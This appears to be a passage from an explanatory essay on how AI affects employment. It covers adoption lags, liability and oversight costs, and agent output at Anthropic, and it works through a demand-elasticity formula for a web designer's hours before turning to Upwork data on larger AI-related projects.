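All this evidence lags behind the technology. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and Borri and colleagues' postings end in July. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index, came out on November 9. Employers have hardly had time to test it, let alone change their staffing, so the small effects so far are weak evidence that today's best models can't do the work.

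Firms would take time to adopt AI even if its abilities stayed fixed. City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing* reports the company's view that the gap between what AI could do and what firms use it for may last for years. The reasons it lists are legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight. Liability is another reason. If an accountant signs false accounts, the client knows whom to sue, but a firm that sends out unchecked AI work takes on that risk itself. Having a person check everything also limits the savings, as the break-even rule shows.

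Firms may also have to reorganise before they gain much. The companies in Anthropic's interviews said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around it. Without such changes, human attention can become the bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic. By August, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of the agents' hours probably went into things that Anthropic would never have paid a person to do, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that agents do six sevenths of the company's work.

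Cheaper work can also increase the amount people want. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work on each project, and the price falls from *P*₀ to *P*₁. Then:

New human hours = old human hours × (1 − *s*) × (*P*₀ / *P*₁)^*ε*

Here *ε* is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If *ε* is 1, halving the price doubles what they buy. If AI does half the work on each of a web designer's projects and the price falls by 45%, demand for the designer's hours falls by a third when *ε* is 0.5, stays the same when *ε* is about 1.16, and rises by 65% when *ε* is 2.

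How much demand grows when work gets cheaper depends on the kind of work. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they get, but it might order ten times as many advertising videos. Borri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hampole and others, who found that AI reduced demand for the tasks exposed to it, but that much of the effect on employment was offset because workers moved to other tasks and the firms that adopted AI grew.

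The Upwork data may show some of the same growth. Clients' fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. On AI-related hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours at nearly the same hourly rate. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI encourages clients to attempt bigger projects, but clients who already have big projects may equally be more likely to ask for AI skills. Upwork could test these explanations by tracking whether the same clients' total spending on freelancers rises or falls after they start using AI.
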